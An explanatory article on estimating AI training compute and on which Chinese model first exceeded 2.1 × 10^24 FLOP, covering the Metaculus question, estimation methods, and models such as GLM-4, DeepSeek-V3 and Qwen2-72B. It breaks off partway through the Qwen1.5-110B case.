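# When Chinese AI labs first trained a model with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's training compute

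## The question and the threshold

In May 2023 Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy, asked when a Chinese AI lab would train a model with at least 2.1 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Metaculus described this as about 10% of the figure for GPT-4, the language model that the American company OpenAI had released that March. A Chinese lab crossed the threshold in the first half of 2024 at the latest, but the exact date depends on which evidence one accepts. Metaculus settled on 28 May 2024, but later estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI point to an earlier run, and the first run that an outsider can check from published details may have come slightly later.

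### FLOP, tokens and parameters

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training software then compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that produce its output, to improve later predictions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in this process.

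That total rises with the size of the model and the amount of training text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills its database of models, gives the common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens would thus need 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, exactly the threshold. Chip makers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. The "FLOPs" in the Metaculus question is the plural of FLOP and refers to a total.

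Two conventions affect the count. Many chips multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP. Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for the length of the numbers. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a collection of draft questions for forecasters, likewise counts a subtraction as one FLOP whether the numbers are 8-bit or 64-bit. Length matters because chips work faster on short numbers. According to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's H100 has twice the peak speed at 8 bits that it has at 16, so a lab that trains with shorter numbers can report more FLOP from the same machines.

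By convention, training compute also covers only the final run, not experiments, failed attempts or evaluation. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates with 90% confidence that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. On those figures, a lab whose final run just met the threshold would have used between 2.5 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on the whole project.

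Training compute is worth measuring mainly because large amounts of it require many chips, which cost money. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the training run itself accounts for about $40 million, including energy. Within a family of models, compute also has a fairly regular relation to performance. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that the EU AI Act also uses training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

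Training compute is a rough measure of how good a model is. Better methods and data let later models do more with less, and a lab can shift its spending from the final run to experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though developing it likely took more compute in total. Crossing the threshold is therefore much stronger evidence of the resources a lab could bring together for one run than of the quality of the resulting model.

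### Why a tenth of GPT-4

The question opened on 30 May 2023 and was set to close on 31 December 2025. Two users of the site, dschwarz and will_aldred, opened a related question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026* (2023), on the same day. Two weeks earlier, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) had asked *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025*. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), which opened on the same day as that earlier question, concerned a commitment to constrain AI capabilities. The common concern seems to have been coordination, since anyone who hopes that the leading developers will agree on limits needs to know how many of them there are and which governments they answer to.

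Metaculus' full criteria for a "frontier AI lab" could not be found. The best clue is a copy of the joint-statement question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. According to *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, the frontier labs as of 28 April 2023 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, while Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join them with roughly ten times more training compute. So the definition depended on training compute, with a cut-off somewhere between the two groups.

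A tenth of GPT-4 would be a natural place for that cut-off. The dates fit as well, since the question about a frontier lab in China resolved Yes on 28 May 2024, the same date that answered the question about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The FLOP question was probably the frontier-lab question put into numbers, though this is not documented. A third question fits less obviously. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved Yes on 6 September 2023, almost nine months before the Chinese question. Presumably the lab that settled it was not Chinese, or the judges would have had little reason to leave the Chinese question open.

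Other writers define the frontier differently. *AI safety forecasting questions* calls a lab "leading" if, in the last two years, it has performed a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest at the time. With GPT-4 as the largest, that threshold would have been 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the Metaculus threshold. Cottier and colleagues count a model as frontier if it was among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out.

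Both of these definitions change as models grow. The threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP is fixed, so it is easy to judge whether a model meets it, but meeting it becomes less significant over time. In 2023, a lab that had just reached it was one order of magnitude behind the best-known model in the world. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have done 23 full GPT-4-scale runs every month.

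From June 2023, a Metaculus question measured the gap between China and the West more directly. *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) was about the delay before a Chinese actor did the same, at roughly five times GPT-4's compute. The threshold of a tenth of GPT-4's compute could be answered sooner. Some observers already expected Chinese labs to go beyond a tenth. In July 2023, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) named Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu among the companies that would have models as capable as GPT-4 "in the near term".

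### Where the figure for GPT-4 comes from

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. SemiAnalysis reports that about 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days, for a total of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

An A100 has a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, the figure that also appears in *GPT-4 Predictions*, an essay from before the model's release. Twenty thousand of them have a combined peak of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The middle of the reported range, 95 days, is 8.2 million seconds. If every chip had run at full speed throughout, the cluster would have performed 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. No real run comes near this, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and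 Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. At 41% the result is Epoch's figure:

20,000 chips × (312 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × (8.2 × 10^6 s) × 0.41 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The 41% utilisation figure is somewhat doubtful because nobody outside OpenAI measured it. It is the value at which the reported chips and days yield the reported total. Its position in the middle of the normal range supports it. At 30% utilisation for 90 days, the same cluster would have reached about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% for 100 days, about 2.7 × 10^25. The number of chips is also uncertain, but errors in the inputs can offset each other. For example, 25,000 chips would have produced the same total at 33% utilisation.

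Epoch AI marks the GPT-4 estimate as "Low-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Its guide to estimation instead uses GPT-4 as the example of a "Speculative" entry, a less certain class with a stated 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that interval runs from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper end is hard to believe because it is twelve times what 20,000 A100s could do in 100 days at full speed, so the reports about the hardware would have to be badly wrong. If those reports are about right, the true figure lies well within a factor of two of the estimate.

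The number nonetheless became the working standard. It was already in use when the question about Chinese labs opened, about six weeks before Patel and Wong published their account of how OpenAI had trained GPT-4. In October 2023 Metaculus used it to settle an older question by the user Tamay, *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022), for which forecasters had collectively predicted 1.3 × 10^25.

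An error in the estimate of GPT-4's training compute would not change the date of the crossing, because the threshold is fixed at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. It would only make the description "a tenth of GPT-4" inaccurate. If the estimate is off by a factor of two, GPT-4 took either 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make the threshold a twentieth of its compute, or 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make it a fifth.

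If the threshold were a true tenth of GPT-4's training compute rather than a fixed 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it could lie anywhere between 1.05 × 10^24 and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Several Chinese models from 2024 fall in or near that range. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the range, and that Alibaba's Qwen-2 used 3.0 × 10^24, which is above the fixed threshold but below the top of the range. GLM-4, from the Beijing company Zhipu, is estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 and would pass any threshold in the range.

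### What a judge must settle first

Even with a fixed compute threshold, the answer to "when will a Chinese AI lab train a model" depends on which date counts. "Train" suggests the day training ended, but labs seldom announce that day, and they can spend months tuning and testing a model before releasing it. In a question about runs of 10^27 FLOP, the RAND Forecasting Initiative avoids this problem by using the publication date. That is practical, but it dates every crossing somewhat late, and it can reverse the order of two labs if one holds its model back for longer.

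"Chinese" can refer to the company or to the place where the model is trained. The RAND Forecasting Initiative goes by the organisation's country. A Manifold question, *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China*, instead requires the run itself to have occurred in China. A Chinese company's run on chips rented abroad would meet the first rule but not the second. The wording "a Chinese AI Lab" favours the first reading, a developer headquartered in the People's Republic of China, wherever its chips are. A developer's headquarters is also easier to establish, because developers often name neither the data centre nor the country in which they trained.

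Epoch AI includes in a model's total the training compute of any pretrained model that its developer used as a component. A Chinese company could therefore pass the threshold by taking a large foreign model with public weights and training it a little further, even though it had done very little of the computation. For a question about what Chinese labs could do, it makes more sense to count only the computation the lab did itself.

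The date depends most on what evidence of training compute is accepted. A strict judge would accept only compute that the developer has stated, or that follows directly from published parameter and token counts. The Manifold question is close to this standard, requiring credible media reports with "a clear and valid calculation of the FLOP count". The RAND Forecasting Initiative also accepts estimates by Epoch AI and other research organisations. Some of those estimates come from benchmark imputation, which infers a model's training compute from its test scores when the developer has disclosed too little. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could change whether a run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP counts, though it would hardly matter for a run at six times the threshold.

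## How to estimate the compute of a training run

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. The most reliable method is to count the operations, which requires knowing the model's size and the amount of training text. Someone who knows only the hardware can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) describes both methods. If developers haven't disclosed the information needed for either, the remaining option is benchmark imputation, which estimates compute from test scores and is much less accurate.

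### Counting the operations

The formula is the rule of thumb from the previous section, with one refinement:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. A dense model uses all of its weights. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The weights in the other experts don't count as active for that token.

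The 6 is about how many FLOP training takes per parameter per token. Nearly all the work is multiplying numbers by matrices of parameters. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to improve the parameters, needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to trace the error back to the previous layer and one to find the correction to the parameters. These add four FLOP, for a total of six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) derives the figure this way.

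Kaplan and colleagues also left out the compute a model uses in the attention step to compare each token with the ones before it. This compute grows with the length of the text rather than with the number of parameters. They considered it negligible when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) is much larger than a twelfth of the text length. That holds for most large models trained on passages of a few thousand tokens, though less well for some mixture-of-experts models.

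Alibaba's Qwen2-72B is a good model to practise on because it is dense and Alibaba published the details. According to Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Alibaba trained it on 7 trillion tokens. The "72B" in its name is rounded. The published dimensions give 80 layers of about 878 million parameters each, plus two vocabulary tables of 1.24 billion each, for a total of 72.7 billion. Therefore:

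6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) ≈ 3.05 × 10^24 FLOP

Qwen2-72B's estimated training compute is 45% above the threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training used 4.36 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the model would have passed the threshold after about 4.8 trillion tokens, a little over two-thirds of the way through its training text.

The result changes slightly depending on what is counted. One of the two vocabulary tables is only used to look up the numbers for each incoming token, which takes almost no arithmetic. Leaving it out gives a total of 3.00 × 10^24 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues left out both tables, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference, which is about 3% for Qwen2-72B. Attention adds about 4% for the 4,096-token passages that Alibaba used for most of the training, and about 30% for the 32,768-token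 passages it used in the last phase.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, puts the training compute of a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model at 394 billion FLOP per token, a tenth less than the formula gives. The reason for this larger discrepancy is unclear. With the paper's figure, training Qwen2-72B took 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and crossed the threshold after 5.3 trillion tokens instead of 4.8 trillion.

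The number of training tokens is the hardest input to verify. Anyone can download Qwen2-72B and count its parameters, but only Alibaba knows how much text it used. The true number of tokens would have to be almost a third below the stated one to bring the run under the threshold. Misreading a report is probably a greater risk than a false statement by the developer. Alibaba also assembled a 12-trillion-token dataset, but among the Qwen2 models it used that dataset only for the smallest, which has half a billion parameters. Someone who assumed that the largest model was trained on it too would get 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate can also be too low if a developer trains on the same text several times and reports only the size of the dataset, because the formula requires the total number of tokens processed across all passes.

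### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The estimate for GPT-4 uses this formula. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because developers often don't report utilisation and the estimator then has to guess it. Sevilla and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models, the bottom of Epoch's current range of 30 to 50%. There is little evidence for such figures. When Epoch AI analysed the causes of growth in training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

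DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes it possible to check one method against the other. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with Nvidia H800 chips, using 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from bulk text. Counting the operations gives:

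6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

For the hardware method, the peak speed follows from measurements by Zhao and colleagues. They recorded 385 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip and gave this as 38.94% of the peak for 16-bit numbers, which implies a peak of about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the chips could have performed at most:

(2.664 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 9.49 × 10^24 FLOP

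The two methods agree if the utilisation was 34.6%, which is plausible but below the 38.94% that DeepSeek measured. The gap comes mostly from attention. Zhao and colleagues put the full training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, while six times 37 billion is 222 billion. Using 250 billion raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the required utilisation to 39.0%, almost exactly the measured value.

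Attention takes a larger share of the compute in DeepSeek-V3 than in Qwen2-72B because DeepSeek-V3 has half as many active parameters but still compares every token with all the earlier ones. Longer passages increase the shortfall. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained the model to handle longer texts in two short phases, whose settings imply about 126 billion tokens. These phases used less than 1% as many tokens as pre-training but took 119,000 chip-hours, 4.5% of the pre-training time.

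Even measured utilisation depends on which operations are counted. Some engineers count every comparison between pairs of tokens, including comparisons with later tokens, which the model must ignore when it predicts. Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 43.73% under this convention, which would put the total at about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies its own formulas to the model's dimensions and gets 2.9 × 10^24. The estimates for this well-documented run therefore range from 2.9 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, all above the threshold. If an equally well-documented run had a central estimate of 2.2 × 10^24, whether it reached the threshold would be open to dispute.

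The close agreement at 39% is limited evidence because every input comes from DeepSeek. The stated total of 2.664 million chip-hours is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours that DeepSeek gives per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have calculated it from the cluster's speed instead of reading it from a log. Zhao and colleagues report that the 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, which is consistent with the stated total.

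An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have assumed 30 to 50% utilisation and estimated between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The run would be below the threshold only if utilisation was under 22%. That would have been surprising for a large run in 2024, but utilisation that low does occur. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Assuming 30 to 50% for that run would overestimate its compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8.

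Errors in the number of chips or the length of the run can be even larger. Companies often announce the size of a whole cluster, though a single run may use only a fraction of it, and the time between the start and end of a project includes repairs and pauses. An unknown number format can also change the estimate, by a factor of four in Epoch AI's example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one chip. If an independent operation count exists, the inputs can be checked by dividing that count by the maximum number of operations the hardware could have performed during the run. A result of 5% or 80% almost certainly means that one of the inputs is wrong.

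### Working back from test scores

Many developers publish too little for either calculation. In April 2024, the month before the Metaculus question resolved, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 models known to have used more than 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have, but whose training details were unconfirmed.

Epoch AI uses benchmark imputation to estimate the training compute of models for which it is undisclosed. It collects the scores of models with known training compute on standard tests, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects) and GPQA (difficult science questions). For each test, it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at low compute, steeply in the middle and slowly again as scores approach their maximum. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed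 model's score. Each test gives one estimate, and Epoch takes the median.

Inferring compute from a score on a sigmoid works best where the curve is steep. Near the top, one or two points in the score can correspond to a large difference in compute. Taking the median over several tests reduces the effect of any one of them, but it can't correct an error they share. The main shared error arises because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. Epoch therefore fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It chose not to estimate compute this way for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others. It also excludes "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate differently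 to training compute.

To test the method, Epoch removed models with known compute from the data, estimated them from the rest and compared the results:

| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
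| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama-3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama-3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama-3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The seven comparisons are a small sample, and three of them come from a single family that Epoch removed all at once.

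DeepSeek-V2 is the most important case for the threshold. It used about half of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10^24, so anyone who had only the scores would have wrongly concluded that it crossed the threshold. Allowing for the method's mean error, a factor of 2.2, would barely have helped, because it only lowers the estimate to about the threshold itself.

The estimates for all three Chinese models in the test were too high. Three cases can't establish a bias, but there are reasons to expect one. Yang and colleagues write that Alibaba added instruction data for many tasks to Qwen2's pre-training and used earlier Qwen models to generate some of the text. Both can raise a model's scores without a matching increase in its own training compute. A lab that is short of chips also has a strong incentive to look for such methods, and the more it succeeds, the more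 its models will score like ones trained with more compute. Test questions that leaked into the training text would also raise scores.

### Common mistakes

Using total instead of active parameters causes the largest errors. With all 671 billion parameters, the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, almost three times the estimate for GPT-4 and 18 times the figure from active parameters. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active. The same mistake would raise its estimate from 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, wrongly placing it far above the threshold. Even with active parameters, the formula's estimate for DeepSeek-V2 is somewhat low because it leaves out attention. Zhao and colleagues give 155 billion FLOP per token where the formula gives 126 billion, but the adjusted total of about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is still well below the threshold.

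Continued pre-training, in which a developer trains a finished model on more text, can make a compute estimate too low or too high. Alibaba made its mixture-of-experts model Qwen2-57B-A14B by copying the weights of the dense Qwen2-7B into a set of experts and training the result on 4.5 trillion more tokens. With 14 billion active parameters, this second stage took about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The "Qwen2 Technical Report" lists 4.5 trillion as the model's trained tokens, and an estimate based on that figure alone would omit the 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the smaller model. Using 14 billion parameters for all 11.5 trillion tokens would give too high a total, because the first 7 trillion were used to train a model with half as many active parameters. The correct total is the sum of the two stages, about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Later versions built on the same base model do not count as new runs of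 that size.

The compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training is harder to estimate. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which uses about two FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. If a lab generates ten answers of equal length and trains on one, it uses about 26 FLOP per active parameter for each token it trains on, more than four times the six that the formula gives. Labs rarely publish how many answers they generated.

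Chip-hours are an unreliable guide to post-training compute. As Zhao and colleagues explain, a chip that generates text one token at a time mostly waits for data from memory, so the utilisation of an ordinary training run doesn't apply. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%, but the share may be much larger for the reasoning models that followed.

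Low-precision arithmetic affects only the hardware method. DeepSeek performed most of V3's matrix multiplications on 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of the chips. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by a typical utilisation of 40% would give an estimate of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the operation count. DeepSeek's own utilisation figure of 39% is relative to the 16-bit peak, and would be about 19% relative to the 8-bit peak. A utilisation figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the peak speed used to calculate it.

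### When an estimate is good enough

A reasonable rule is to divide the estimate by the largest error factor expected from the method, and to count the model as having reached the threshold only if the result is still at least 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

For an operation count from published active parameters and tokens, a margin of 20% should be enough, which requires an estimate of at least 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The alternative counts for Qwen2-72B and DeepSeek-V3 were at most 12% below the formula's result. Epoch AI's most certain class, "Confident", is too coarse for a fully documented run, because it also covers estimates in which Epoch had to assume the utilisation. Its 90% interval is a factor of three in either direction, and a margin that wide would rule out both models. An estimate between about 1.8 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP needs a closer count that includes attention, or independent evidence about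 the hardware.

If a developer publishes a run's chip-hours but not its utilisation, the run should count as reaching 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP only if it does so at an assumed utilisation of 30%, or about 20% on recent chips such as the B300. DeepSeek-V3 qualifies, with an estimated 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 30%.

A compute estimate based on test scores alone should count as evidence that a model crossed the threshold only if it is at least about 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. This standard would exclude Qwen-2, whose imputed compute is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, even though that model did cross. Test scores are more useful for checking a developer's published figures. For Qwen-2, they imply that a model with 72.7 billion parameters was trained on about 7.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported 7 trillion, which is close enough that a large overstatement is unlikely.

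## Which Chinese model crossed first

The strongest early candidate is GLM-4, which Zhipu released on 16 January 2024. Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was almost six times the threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, is the first Chinese model that can be shown to exceed the threshold using its developer's own figures. Metaculus's date, 28 May 2024, matches no known release. Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 may have crossed first, in October 2023, but Baidu disclosed too little to tell.

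### The candidates

The table covers Chinese models that were large enough, or famous enough for their size, to be worth checking. "Report" means the size and token count come from the developer's technical report. "Quoted" means the figures are widely repeated, often from a launch event, and a judge should check them against the developer's documents before relying on them.

| Model and developer | Release | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Basis | Over the threshold? |
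|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0, BAAI | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion in total | Unknown | None possible | Quoted size | Very unlikely |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Baidu | December 2021 | 260 billion | Uncertain | 6 × 10^23 at 400 billion tokens | Quoted size, assumed tokens | Very unlikely |
| GLM-130B, Tsinghua and Zhipu | August 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | Report | No |
| PanGu-Σ, Huawei | March 2023 | 1.085 trillion in total | 329 billion | Below 1.4 × 10^24 | Quoted chips and time | No |
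| Hunyuan, Tencent | September 2023 | Over 100 billion | Over 2 trillion | At least 1.2 × 10^24 | Quoted | Probably not |
| ERNIE 4.0, Baidu | October 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | None possible | None | Roughly even odds |
| Qwen-72B, Alibaba | November 2023 | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | Quoted | No |
| GLM-4 (0116), Zhipu | January 2024 | About 200 billion, implied | Up to 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate | Very likely |
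| Step-2 preview, StepFun | March 2024 | About 1 trillion in total | Unknown | None possible | Quoted size | Unclear |
| abab 6.5, MiniMax | April 2024 | About 1 trillion in total | Unknown | None possible | Quoted size | Unclear |
| SenseNova 5.0, SenseTime | April 2024 | Active number unknown | Over 10 trillion | None possible | Quoted tokens | Probably |
| Qwen1.5-110B, Alibaba | April 2024 | 111 billion | About 3 trillion, assumed | 2.0 × 10^24 | Quoted size, inferred tokens | Too close to call |
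| DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek | May 2024 | 21 billion active | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | Quoted, outside estimate agrees | No |
| Yi-Large, 01.AI | May 2024 | Over 100 billion | Unknown | None possible | Quoted size | Probably |
| Doubao-pro, ByteDance | May 2024 (first version) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2.5 × 10^25 | Outside estimate | Very likely, but perhaps for a later version |
| Qwen2-72B, Alibaba | June 2024 | 72.7 billion | 7 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Report | Yes |

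### Why a trillion parameters did not mean a large run

In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, then the best-known language model. In March 2023 Huawei followed with PanGu-Σ, which had 1.085 trillion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so their total parameter counts are a poor indication of how much compute their training took.

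PanGu-Σ shows how misleading the headline can be. Huawei's commonly quoted figure for its training text is 329 billion tokens. Someone who put the total parameter count into the standard formula would get:

6 × (1.085 × 10^12) × (329 × 10^9) ≈ 2.14 × 10^24 FLOP

On that calculation PanGu-Σ crossed the threshold, by 2%, more than two months before Metaculus asked the question. The hardware rules this out. Huawei reportedly used 512 of its own Ascend 910 chips for about 100 days. With a peak speed of at most 320 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, the whole cluster could have performed no more than:

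512 × (8.64 × 10^6 s) × (320 × 10^12 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.42 × 10^24 FLOP

That is two-thirds of the threshold, even at 100% utilisation. At a normal utilisation of 30 to 50%, the run would have used between 4 × 10^23 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

BAAI published neither a token count nor the length of the run for Wu Dao 2.0, so its training compute can't be calculated the same way. If all 1.75 trillion parameters are counted, 200 billion tokens would be enough to cross, which is why the model sometimes looks like a candidate. The best evidence against it is the goal that some of the same people set for a later model, GLM-130B. Jie Tang, the Tsinghua University professor who led the Wu Dao work, also led the team that began training GLM-130B in late 2021. According to *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Zhipu's account of its models, the team aimed to match or surpass GPT-3 and to learn how to train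 successfully at the scale of 100 billion parameters. That would be an odd goal for a group that had already completed a run several times larger than GPT-3's.

GLM-130B is a dense model, and its developers documented it well. They finished training it in July 2022, after 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English according to slides from Tsinghua University (2023). The formula gives 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15% of the threshold. The figure for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, is almost the same, so the team had matched GPT-3's training compute about two years after GPT-3's release. A model of this size would have needed 2.7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

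The group kept training models of this size, though it is unclear for how long. In *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, a 2024 talk, Tang labelled the base model "~1TB" and a later stage for code "~0.4TB". If these are trillions of tokens, and if both stages trained the same 130-billion-parameter model, the total would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold.

ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which Baidu developed with the state-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory, was also dense and twice the size of GLM-130B. It would have needed about 1.35 trillion training tokens to reach 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Estimates of how much text it was trained on vary, but that would have been more than three times as many tokens as GLM-130B and more than four times as many as GPT-3, at a time when developers were still using most extra compute to make models larger. If it had trained on 400 billion tokens, as GLM-130B did, it would have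 used 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

BaGuaLu, a paper on "brain scale" models, describes an even larger model, with 14.5 trillion parameters, and a Chinese supercomputer with over 37 million processor cores (listed in the reading list of Tang (2024), *GLM*, a talk in Chinese). BaGuaLu reports training speeds above 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, the machine would have needed 24 days to reach 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. But the researchers were measuring how fast it could train such a model, and did not claim to have trained one to completion. So at least one machine in China was probably fast enough by early 2022, but there is no sign that anybody used it for a run of this length.

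Few Chinese developers were near the threshold when the question opened. Epoch AI later counted the Chinese models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the threshold. It found four by the end of 2022, six by 30 May 2023 and about 50 by the start of 2024. A model that crossed the threshold before the second half of 2023 would have used far more compute than nearly every other model Chinese labs are known to have trained by then.

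### The near misses

During 2023 Chinese labs shifted from adding parameters to adding training text, and their runs quickly approached the threshold. Tencent introduced Hunyuan in September 2023, and it was usually reported to have "more than" 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. Those minimum figures give 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The true total would have to be 75% higher to cross the threshold. That is possible given the loose wording, but Tencent would probably have advertised 3 trillion tokens if it had trained on that many.

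Alibaba's Qwen-72B, from November 2023, had a similar total. With 72 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, it took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 62% of the threshold. It would have needed almost 4.9 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba reported "over 3 trillion", which would not ordinarily mean as many as 4.9 trillion.

Qwen1.5-110B is the most awkward case. Alibaba released it in late April 2024 with 111 billion parameters and did not give a token count for it. The later Qwen2 report puts the training data of the Qwen1.5 series at 3 trillion tokens. If that holds for the largest model too:

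6 × (111 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

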